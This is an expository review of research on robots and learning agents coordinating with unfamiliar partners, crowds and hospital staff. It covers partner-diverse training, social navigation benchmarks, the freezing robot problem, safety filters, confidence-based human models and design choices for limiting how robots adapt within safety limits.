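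In the passing game, training with a varied population of partners helps only if the program can observe its partner before choosing a side. Suppose half the partners keep left and half keep right. A program that must choose in advance still scores 0.5 on average with either side. If it can respond to the partner's first step, it can score 1. A program trained by self-play never learns to do this because its partner always does the same thing. Training with a varied population can teach this response, but it will help with a person only if her first step means what it meant among the training partners.

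Kang and colleagues argue that such populations often contain partners that behave alike, or that differ only at random. Their alternative, state blocking, makes partners differ in purposeful ways. During training, it picks a situation, such as standing on a particular square, and subtracts a penalty from the partner's reward:

partner's reward = ordinary reward − α × (1 if the partner enters the blocked situation, otherwise 0)

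In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to a blocked place. A partner that has to avoid one side of a corridor will learn to use the other, and blocking different places produces partners with different habits. The main program trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but it receives no information about what each partner is avoiding. Blocking the only supply of onions would produce a useless partner, so the method estimates how much each block would lower the score and gradually stops choosing the most damaging ones.

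The table gives average scores on the grid and in the ring-shaped kitchen. "Others" are agents trained by the same method from different random starting points.

| Training method | Grid, with copies | Grid, with others | Kitchen, with copies | Kitchen, with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 990 | 77 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 987 | 236 | 159 | 166 |
| State blocking | 982 | 957 | 333 | 316 |

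Pairing agents trained by the same method is a weak test of how well they would work with people. If every training run produced a robot that kept left, the robots would pass each other smoothly but collide with people who keep right. Kang and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with ones trained by other methods, and with 40 people who played 60-second games. State blocking gave the highest scores with people in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. However, the researchers had tuned its settings separately for each game, which a robot maker could not do for every corridor.

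### New kitchens as well as new partners

A household robot has to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen and an unfamiliar cook at the same time. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens also made agents better at working with new partners, without a population of training partners. A plausible reason is that a routine tied to one layout is useless in the next, so the agent has to learn something more general.

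Zhang and colleagues found that training in varied surroundings doesn't fully remove private conventions. In their task, which is much like the passing game, two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained in many layouts coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the goal positions and partners were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied layouts and varied partners.

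An earlier attempt to combine the two kinds of variety had done poorly with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. They train partners by self-play across thousands of generated kitchens, and keep early, middle and late copies of each.
2. They train a new agent with six of these partners and their earlier copies, again across generated kitchens.
3. While it learns to play, the agent also has to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. This depends on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn to anticipate its partner.

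Without the prediction task, performance with new partners clearly dropped. The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearer pot held one onion and the other pot held two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot and relied on the partner to add the last one. With a poor partner, it tended to fill the other pot itself so at least one soup would start cooking.

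Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people online to play one short game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens. The combined agent scored significantly higher than the other five, and players rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. It had never seen the kitchen it played in, although four of the other agents had trained there.

The result supports training on variety, but it doesn't show that more variety among partners is always better. On one measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the combined method's population averaged 0.30 across the five standard kitchens. A population built by a method called CoMeDi averaged 0.43, yet its agent did worse with people. The variety of kitchens and the prediction task evidently mattered too. Zhang and colleagues say their agent is limited by the variety of its training partners and kitchens, and that increasing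 this variety may bring further gains.

### Carrying objects together

Players in Overcooked choose from six actions and move one square at a time, whereas a person carrying a table can push a little harder, turn it a few degrees too far or let go early. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind state blocking, introduces a simulation where these details matter. Two players move objects through narrow passages to a goal, and the largest objects need both of them.

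The team recorded more than 1,000 games between pairs of students, 36 in all, and split the recordings into two groups with no student in both. They trained agents on each group and then paired agents across the groups. An "unseen" partner in this test is therefore a program that imitates students whose games were not in the agent's training data.

Their own method, BASS, extends the recordings before imitating them. If a player starts and ends a move in the same places in two recordings, BASS swaps the partner's behaviour between them, which usually produces two new games that still make sense. During play, BASS considers four possible actions, predicts the result of each, including the partner's likely move, and picks the one that should leave the objects closest to the goal.

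The table compares BASS with CoMeDi on two maps. The scores are the share of objects delivered, with larger ones counting double.

| | Handing objects over, seen partner | Handing objects over, unseen partner | Turning a large object through gaps, seen partner | Turning a large object through gaps, unseen partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| BASS | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

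On the handover map, CoMeDi lost two-fifths of its score with unseen partners, while BASS lost only a tenth. On the other map, where the two players had to coordinate their movements continuously, both lost about 21 percentage points. BASS still scored higher there, but human recordings did little to limit its loss.

Kang and colleagues suggest that CoMeDi's partners differ too little in how they move. Reinforcement learning in this setting needs frequent rewards for progress, which may lead all the partners to move similarly even when they choose different routes. However, CoMeDi learns by reinforcement learning rather than from the students' recordings, so it is unclear what counts as a "seen" partner for it.

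Thirty-two people then played with BASS and the imitation program it builds on. Averaged over all 12 maps, BASS scored 0.65 with people, compared with 0.30 with unseen programs, while the imitation program scored 0.39 with people and 0.26 with unseen programs. The comparison is rough because the agents that played with people may have trained on more of the recordings. People may also have compensated for the agents' mistakes. Because Kang and colleagues had removed the worst recordings, the programs that imitated students may have lacked practice at this, like the agent that Yang and colleagues trained only on the best games.

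A team can therefore earn a high joint score even when one member is a poor partner. When Kang and colleagues inspected the games with people, they found that BASS failed to help when needed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the imitation program. A nurse working with such a robot might still finish the job, but she would be doing part of the robot's work.

### Two arms and a cabinet

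*Co2Gen* (Loo, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested coordination on two small physical robot arms that faced each other across a table. In one task, one arm opened a cabinet, the other put a cube inside, and the first closed the cabinet. In the other, the arms stacked two cubes. Each arm ran its own vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The models could not exchange messages, so each had to time its movements using its camera images.

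Models trained on recordings of one arm doing its part alone failed to coordinate, because the recordings contained no other arm to wait for. Recordings of both arms working together helped greatly, but people have to operate both arms to make them. Loo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write the joint plans instead. In one plan, an arm checks every quarter of a second whether the first cube is in place, and returns to its starting position if the cube has not appeared after 40 checks. The robots carried out the plans, a person discarded the failures, and the models trained on 50 examples per task.

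Loo and colleagues report that these models did as well as models trained on human-operated recordings, including with human partners they had never worked with. But the tests between arms used 20 trials per method, so a real difference of 20 percentage points in success rate could easily go unnoticed. The tasks also had fixed roles and an obvious order. A cooperative person can wait for a slow arm or place a cube where the arm will find it, so success with people doesn't necessarily mean that the robot adapted to them.

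### The same people in a hurry

A robot may also meet familiar people in an unfamiliar state. Prediction programs make larger errors on ACME's crowds than on older recordings, but those errors alone don't show whether a robot would behave worse among such crowds or whether a different navigation program would do better. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of navigation program by simulating the same encounters with different populations of pedestrians.

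The researchers took 600 invented personas from a public collection and had a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answer questions about how each persona would react to a robot in eight situations. They used a fixed formula to turn the answers into seven numbers, including walking speed, preferred distance and readiness to yield. They formed eight populations, among them people in a hurry, people who need mobility support and people with little trust in robots. They then ran 312 encounters for each combination of population and robot controller, using three controllers, for a total of 7,488.

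The reactive controller changes course only when a collision is close. The early-yielding controller plans further ahead, pulls aside and waits. The reciprocal controller assumes that the robot and the pedestrian will each do part of the avoiding.

| | Reactive | Early yielding | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
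| Hit a wall or other obstacle | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Average delay to pedestrians | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |

The controller that seems most polite hit pedestrians about twice as often as the others and ran out of time most often, possibly because a robot 70 centimetres wide still fills much of a 1.8-metre passage after pulling aside. The delivery robot that Japanese participants liked for moving over early also kept driving, which may matter as much.

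To isolate the effect of haste, Tan and colleagues gave a deadline to 202 personas who were in no great hurry and changed nothing else. They checked how often the deadline reversed the ranking of two controllers. For example, if relaxed pedestrians lose 0.8 seconds with one controller and 1.0 with another, but hurried pedestrians lose 1.2 and 0.9, the ranking has reversed. Rankings by the robot's travel time reversed in 8.6 per cent of comparisons, and rankings by average pedestrian delay in 22.4 per cent. The deadline reduced delays with the reactive and reciprocal controllers but increased them with early yielding.

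A hospital that chose its robot by delivery time would therefore probably choose the same one for a calm ward as for a busy one, but it could miss that a different robot was now better for the staff. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Tan and colleagues did not calibrate the personas against real people and warn against treating the personas as estimates of any city or culture. In a smaller test, other formulas for turning answers into movement gave reversal rates for pedestrian delay of 24 to 38 per cent. With a second model of pedestrian movement, the rate rose from 10.5 to 35.2 per cent on the encounters that both models could complete. Under both models, rankings by pedestrian delay were much less stable than rankings by robot travel time.

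All three controllers follow hand-written rules, so the study doesn't show how a learned controller would perform. But it found that the controller that performs best with one fixed test population, however varied, can be the wrong choice for another.

### What people do around cleaning robots

People at an airport have more options than the simulated pedestrians, who could slow down, yield or go round the robot. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport during normal opening hours. Most of the people in the videos were passengers who had not come to take part in a robot experiment.

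The robots were technically proficient but still disrupted the people around them. Sometimes a robot stopped suddenly, and a person nearby stopped too, unsure whether it was giving way. Others could then get stuck behind them. Brown and colleagues relate this to earlier research on self-driving cars, which seemed to wait for another driver and then set off just as that driver did.

The robots also had trouble recognising who was together. Pedestrians avoid walking through a group, and they can recognise a parent and child as a pair even when they are some distance apart. A program that uses only distance and direction could treat the pair as strangers and send the robot between them. The robots did not recognise what different places were for, either. Standing in front of a counter means something different from standing behind it, though both spots may look like free floor on the robot's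 map.

People sometimes react to robots in ways unrelated to getting past them. Brown and colleagues cite studies in which children played with a robot's sensors and passers-by in Tallinn freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. Partners in Overcooked have no such actions available to them.

The sudden stops are the sceptics' best evidence. The person hesitates because the robot has stopped, so recordings made before the robot arrived could not contain that hesitation. If engineers change how the robot stops, people will react differently again. Supporters of varied training can answer that simulated partners also react to the agent during training, so it practises dealing with the effects of its own behaviour, though only with the reactions those partners happen to have. The videos do not show how far this practice would carry over, because they show the troubles of existing cleaning robots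 without comparing them with robots trained on varied partners.

### Who counted as unseen

The word "unseen" covers very different degrees of unfamiliarity in these studies.

| Study | Who or what was new | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, state blocking | Agents from other training runs and other methods, then people | 40, in a game |
| Zhang and colleagues | Other agents, imitations of recorded players and new kitchens, then people | 73, in a game |
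| Kang and colleagues, *Moving Out* | Programs imitating other students, then people | 32, in a physical simulation |
| Loo and colleagues | Human partners the models had never worked with | Yes, with robot arms |
| Tan and colleagues | Invented personas, and the same personas with a deadline | None |
| Brown and colleagues | Passengers meeting working robots | Yes, but no test of training |

In the three studies with games or simulations, the new people used the same controls as the training partners and had the same goal as the agent. Under those conditions, varied training helped agents coordinate with strangers across separate studies using different methods. People in a corridor aren't restricted to a fixed set of actions, and someone coming the other way may not care whether the robot reaches its destination.

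The studies also drew on a narrow range of people. The recordings behind *Moving Out* came from college students, and Zhang and colleagues recruited people who do online tasks for pay. Only Tan and colleagues included pedestrians who need mobility support. They gave some of these pedestrians a lower top speed but represented everyone as a disc, so their simulation had no wheelchairs that could block a passage or canes that a robot could run over.

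## How much a robot may adapt within its safety limits

A hospital robot will eventually meet someone who moves unlike anyone in its training data, such as a wheelchair user who can't step aside. Fixed safety limits protect such a person because they don't depend on what the robot has learned. But they can also stop the robot from following or learning a local norm. With adjustable limits, it could pass closer where people pass closely and drive faster where everyone gives way. However, those limits would depend on predictions about people, which are most likely to be wrong when someone behaves unexpectedly.

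Making the robot more cautious does not settle the dispute. In Yang and colleagues' crossing game, language models became overly cautious when their prompt prioritized avoiding collisions. In Tan and colleagues' simulation, the controller that yielded early hit pedestrians about twice as often as the other two controllers.

### Crowds with no safe path

The freezing robot problem is the best-known case of self-defeating caution. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless detours, although a usable path normally exists.

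Vague predictions may explain only part of the problem. If the robot assumes that everyone keeps walking at the same speed and direction, its uncertainty grows with every second it looks ahead, until the places where people might be cover the whole room. Many engineers therefore tried to sharpen the predictions. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even if the robot knew everyone's exact future path, each extra person would take up more of the floor, and a dense enough crowd would leave no gap. Three people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a wide detour, even if they would let it through. In one run in a cafeteria, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

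The mistake is to treat people's paths as fixed whatever the robot does, when in fact people make room for each other. A planner could assume that everyone will give way to any path the robot picks, but Trautman warns that this would produce an obnoxious and potentially dangerous robot. His alternative treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths together. It starts with a separate statistical model of each walker's likely paths. For each pair of walkers at each moment, it then multiplies the probability of a set of paths by

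1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they leave, and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99 and an illustrative *h* of half a metre, the factor is 0.01 if both would be in the same spot, 0.40 at half a metre and 0.87 at one metre. Sets of paths that contain a collision therefore become very unlikely. In the likeliest set, everyone bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own part of it. If someone does not give way, the evidence of her movements outweighs the assumption as she comes closer, and the robot goes round her.

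In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested a cooperative planner, which assumes that people will make room for the robot, in 488 runs through a university cafeteria. At nearly one person per square metre, it did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so assuming that people would make room also made the robot safer in this crowd. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

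However, a robot with a good model of cooperation must still obey a fixed limit. In the earlier example, the protective distance was 1.09 metres for a robot moving at 1 metre per second. At one person per square metre, a circle of that radius contains 3.7 people on average. Slowing to 0.25 metres per second shrinks the distance to 0.56 metres, but the circle still contains about one person. A robot that obeyed this limit would hardly move in the cafeteria, however well it predicted people's paths. To work there, it would have to be gentle enough to rely on limiting contact force instead of keeping its distance. The assumption that people make room also held up in a test at a single American university, but a patient on crutches may be unable to move aside.

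*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) studies mixed crowds that the robot can only partly see, and reports fewer collisions and shorter journeys than with earlier methods. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) instead explores giving blind users of guide robots more control, partly so that they can respond when the robot freezes.

### Errors that a filter hides

Even when a limit leaves the robot room to adapt, it can still interfere with learning. In the earlier example, a safety filter let the robot approach a person one metre away at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Whether the learned controller commands 0.6 or 2 metres per second, the robot moves at 0.5. Both commands earn the same reward, so the reward does not train the controller to choose the lower speed.

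Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe two consequences. A controller that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. If it trains without the filter and meets it only in use, it may keep pushing against the limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the robot's movements jerky. Their remedy is to train with the filter on and penalise corrections:

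reward = ordinary reward − α × (commanded action − corrected action)²

With α = 1, the penalty is now 0.01 for the command of 0.6 and 2.25 for the command of 2, so the controller can learn from its error. In tests with a small drone, this kind of training improved performance and made flight smoother.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safety filter need not reduce performance, even if the controller has no information about the filter. The paper proves that a controller trained behind a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe controller, provided that the filter stays on. In simulated tasks, the filtered controllers had no safety violations during training, and their final performance at least matched that of unfiltered controllers.

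A perfect filter intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of situations in which it can stay safe indefinitely. Engineers would struggle to work out that set for a robot among people, because it depends on everything a person might do. The proof also assumes that the surroundings follow fixed rules, but people get used to robots and change how they walk around them. It covers performance only after the controller has finished learning, so it doesn't show how well the robot will perform with the patients it meets before then.

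Filters can also corrupt evidence about norms. Suppose the controller commands a pass at 0.4 metres, the filter widens it to 0.8, and the nurse walks on without complaint. If the program stores the command with her reaction, it will learn that 0.4 metres is acceptable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that some learning algorithms have to store the command, while others can store the corrected action. A robot that learns norms should record both, and use the corrected action when it interprets people's reactions. Penalising corrections also has a drawback if people on the ward normally pass each other at a distance the filter forbids, because the robot will learn to avoid the distance everyone else uses.

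Some researchers let the filter learn as well. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports good results in simulation, but they depended on several design choices. A filter for a cart balancing a pole could not combine reliable protection with good performance without one of these choices, and was safe but too restrictive without another. Engineers would also have to reassess a filter whenever it changed, which a fixed filter was meant to avoid.

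### Finding out by trying

A robot that always passes people at 1.2 metres cannot learn whether they would accept 0.8 metres unless it tries passing that close. The safety limits keep the trial from injuring anyone, because the robot can slow down enough to pass at 0.8 metres, but it may still offend people.

A robot needs 29 passes in a row without an objection to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one person in ten objects, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. If three people in ten object, the first objection will come after three or four passes on average, and the robot can stop there. This works only if people show their annoyance, and many just walk on. It also matters who is sampled, because the reactions of 29 calm nurses are no evidence of how a patient who has just had a hip operation will react.

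Some experiments are much less disruptive. Giving way early now and then, to see whether people still step aside, takes the robot a few seconds and is unlikely to upset anyone. But the robot can't find the closest acceptable distance by keeping further away than it needs to. Developers can instead test distances with volunteers before the robot goes into service. Shiba and colleagues did this in a pilot study for their delivery robot, with a person controlling it. In early trials, avoiding people from two or four metres away had looked abrupt and made the robot seem less safe. Ten participants then tried six, eight and ten metres. They found six metres uncomfortably close, and ten metres confused some of them, so the team chose eight. This avoided experimenting on people in a real corridor, but the robot's behaviour now depends on the preferences of a very small group.

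### Small updates that add up

A robot that keeps learning in service can also drift from the behaviour engineers tested. Suppose its software accepts any update that changes the passing distance by no more than 2 per cent. A robot that passed people at 1.2 metres in its tests would pass them at 0.44 metres after 50 updates that each cut the distance by 2 per cent, though every update met the rule. If the software instead limited the total change from the tested distance to 10 per cent, it would block the sixth update.

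The robot's updates may well reinforce one another. If it learns to expect people to step aside and drives more assertively, more of them will step aside. It could end up assuming that everyone will give way, like the planner Trautman warned against. Fixed limits on speed and distance would stop this drift before it became dangerous, but the robot could become very unpleasant first.

### Noticing that the human model fails

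A robot could avoid some of these problems if it noticed when its predictions stopped working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model of how people choose a movement *u*:

P(u) = exp(β × Q(u)) / Σ exp(β × Q(u′))

*Q* measures how well a movement serves the goal the robot attributes to the person, and the sum covers all the movements open to her. When β is large, the model predicts that she will take the best route almost every time. When β is zero, all movements are equally likely. Researchers usually fix β and interpret it as a measure of how rational people are. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model and update it by Bayes' rule after each movement.

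Suppose a person in a corridor can keep to her side (*Q* = 0), drift towards the middle (*Q* = −1) or cut across in front of the robot (*Q* = −2). The robot considers two values of β. With β = 3, the chance that she cuts across is 0.2 per cent, and with β = 0.1 it is 30 per cent. The robot starts out 90 per cent sure that β = 3.

Suppose that, if she does cut across, the robot fails to stop in time in 20 per cent of cases at 1 metre per second, 5 per cent at 0.5 and 1 per cent at 0.25. It chooses the fastest of these speeds that keeps the collision risk below 1 per cent, the threshold Fisac and colleagues used.

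| What she has done | Probability that β is low | Chance that she cuts across | Robot's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 3% | 1.0 m/s |
| Drifted towards the middle once | 44% | 13% | 0.5 m/s |
| Drifted towards the middle twice | 85% | 25% | 0.25 m/s |

Four movements on her own side would bring the robot back to full speed. A robot with β fixed at 3 would stay at 1 metre per second throughout, and one with β fixed at 0.1 would move very slowly past everybody.

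Fisac and colleagues tested the method by recording 48 walks by 16 people and simulating a small drone flying among them. In some walks, people went round a coffee spill that the drone did not know about. The drone that inferred β generally kept further from them than drones with a fixed high or low β, and it also reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a place the drone did not expect, the drone that inferred β kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds earlier. When people walked straight to a known goal, inferring β did not worsen the drone's performance.

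These people were recordings and could not react to the drone. The method assumes that real people won't react either, so in a crowd it could bring back the freezing problem. It also slightly underestimates the collision risk, because it uses the riskiest single moment of a path instead of the risk along the whole path. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for this.

A robot can tell from low confidence that its model is wrong, but not why. If the Michigan robot expected everyone in Singapore to pass on the right, it would slow down for nearly every visitor. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence as a signal to re-estimate the model. The robot should be cautious when one person drifts across the corridor, but if hundreds do, it should change its default expectation.

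The same idea can protect a robot from learning the wrong lesson. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a person who pushes a robot arm for a reason the robot cannot represent. Perhaps she is turning a cup upright, while the robot knows only about the cup's height. The robot calculates the least effort that would have produced the same change in height, and compares it with her actual effort:

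confidence = constant / (actual effort − least effort)

If a person used an effort of 10 to lower the robot's arm when 9 would have been enough, the difference is 1. If she used 10 to turn the cup, which also changed its height slightly, and an effort of 1 would have been enough for that change in height, the difference is 9 and the robot's confidence is nine times lower. The robot converts this confidence into a probability that the push concerned something in its model, and learns proportionally less from the push when that probability is low.

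Twelve people tried the method on a real robot arm, correcting the cup's height in two tasks and its angle in two others. In one height task and one angle task, the robot could not represent what they were correcting. The method significantly reduced false learning in those two tasks, and participants noticed the improvement. It made no significant difference in the other two, where the robot could represent the correction. The method did not enable the robot to learn anything it could not represent, and participants did not rate the robot's understanding of the task significantly higher.

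The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation. In another experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a preference the robot could not represent. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred that they wanted to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that robots that can consider more explanations will make this mistake more often, because one of them will nearly always fit.

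A further danger with social norms is that the robot will ignore the people whose behaviour it is least able to interpret. If patients keep pushing it away because of a norm it cannot represent, it will discount every push. Bobu and colleagues propose switching to a richer set of explanations when the robot's confidence stays low. A hospital could also have the robot report such pushes to staff, who can ask the patients what was wrong.

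*CoopUQ* (2026) steers several robots among people using forecasts that account for both uncertainty and cooperation. The 48 trials took place in four indoor settings, and nobody had told the pedestrians to avoid the robots. The robots succeeded in all 16 trials with one pedestrian, 15 of 16 with two and 14 of 16 with three. These differences are too small to establish a trend. Some robots ran out of time, mainly because they slowed down or moved back and forth among furniture and people. Robots could also hit a wall when people surrounded them, much as Trautman's robot had in the cafeteria.

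### Four designs

Designers can restrict adaptation in several ways. In the table, "envelope" means the range of speeds, forces, distances and tasks that the safety assessment covered.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs | Who decides when a local norm conflicts with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning frozen at deployment | The behaviour that engineers tested | The robot never corrects its mistakes about local norms | The manufacturer, before delivery |
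| Adaptation inside a fixed envelope | People's physical safety, whatever the robot learns | Manners can drift, and some norms remain out of reach | Whoever sets the envelope in the safety assessment |
| Limits that may tighten but not loosen | People who need more room or time than engineers assumed | False alarms can leave the robot permanently slow | Staff or the robot can add caution, but only a new assessment can remove it |
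| Updates released after retesting | Tested behaviour, including manners | Delay and the expense of testing | The manufacturer and the hospital, after seeing the results |

Freezing a robot's learning makes it predictable, but it then can't adjust as the people around it change. If it passes people on the wrong side in Singapore, it will keep doing so until someone replaces its software. A robot that keeps learning within fixed safety limits can switch sides after a few days of observation, since either side can be equally safe. This design best fits the EU's Machinery Regulation, which requires self-evolving machines to stay within a defined task and movement space.

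Safety limits that can only tighten can make a robot useless. If each alarm cuts its top speed by 10 per cent, ten false alarms leave it at about 35 per cent of the original. A better rule would let the robot return to the tested limit when the alarm has passed, but never go beyond it. Fisac's method could do this by slowing the robot for an unpredictable person and then restoring its normal speed. But tightening one limit can create another danger. A robot that must keep further from a person on its left may have to move closer to someone on its right, or to the wall.

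Of these designs, only retesting can safely widen a robot's limits, and only if the tests go beyond ordinary conditions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds include no tests at densities outside those used in development. An update tested only at those densities could pass and still fail when crowds arrive at the start of visiting hours. Rules, maps and default passing sides are fairly easy to retest in batches, but a robot that adapts to each patient can't wait weeks for a retested update.

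The designs can be combined. The robot could choose its passing side and adjust its manners within the envelope, and slow down when its predictions fail, while the envelope itself would change only through a retested update. If staff and visitors normally squeeze into a full lift together but the protective distance keeps the robot out, the robot should wait, even if it has watched people squeeze in a thousand times. The hospital can ask for a new assessment, perhaps with a slower robot that relies on limiting contact force. The decision should not rest on the robot's observations alone, because they will not include patients too frail to enter a crowded lift.

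### Testing safety and manners together

To compare these designs, researchers would need to measure safety and norm-following in the same test. The cafeteria study measured safety and efficiency. Shiba and colleagues came closer by asking participants about safety, smoothness and politeness after each encounter and measuring their walking speed. In the straight corridor, participants found the robot that moved over early safer and smoother. They also rated it more polite than the versions that slowed down or kept a constant speed, but not significantly more polite than the one that stopped. It did not help them walk faster.

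In this study, "safety" meant how secure people felt, and the robot did not learn from them. The researchers also excluded anyone who had lived in Japan for less than a year and one participant who openly provoked the robot. These choices make sense in a study of ordinary residents, but newcomers and provocative people are a good test of whether an adaptive robot stays safe. One of the eight scenarios in *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) is such a case, in which a "curious person" follows the robot and blocks its way. Researchers could run that encounter before and after a robot adapts to a ward, and record how close it comes to the person and what bystanders think of its behaviour.
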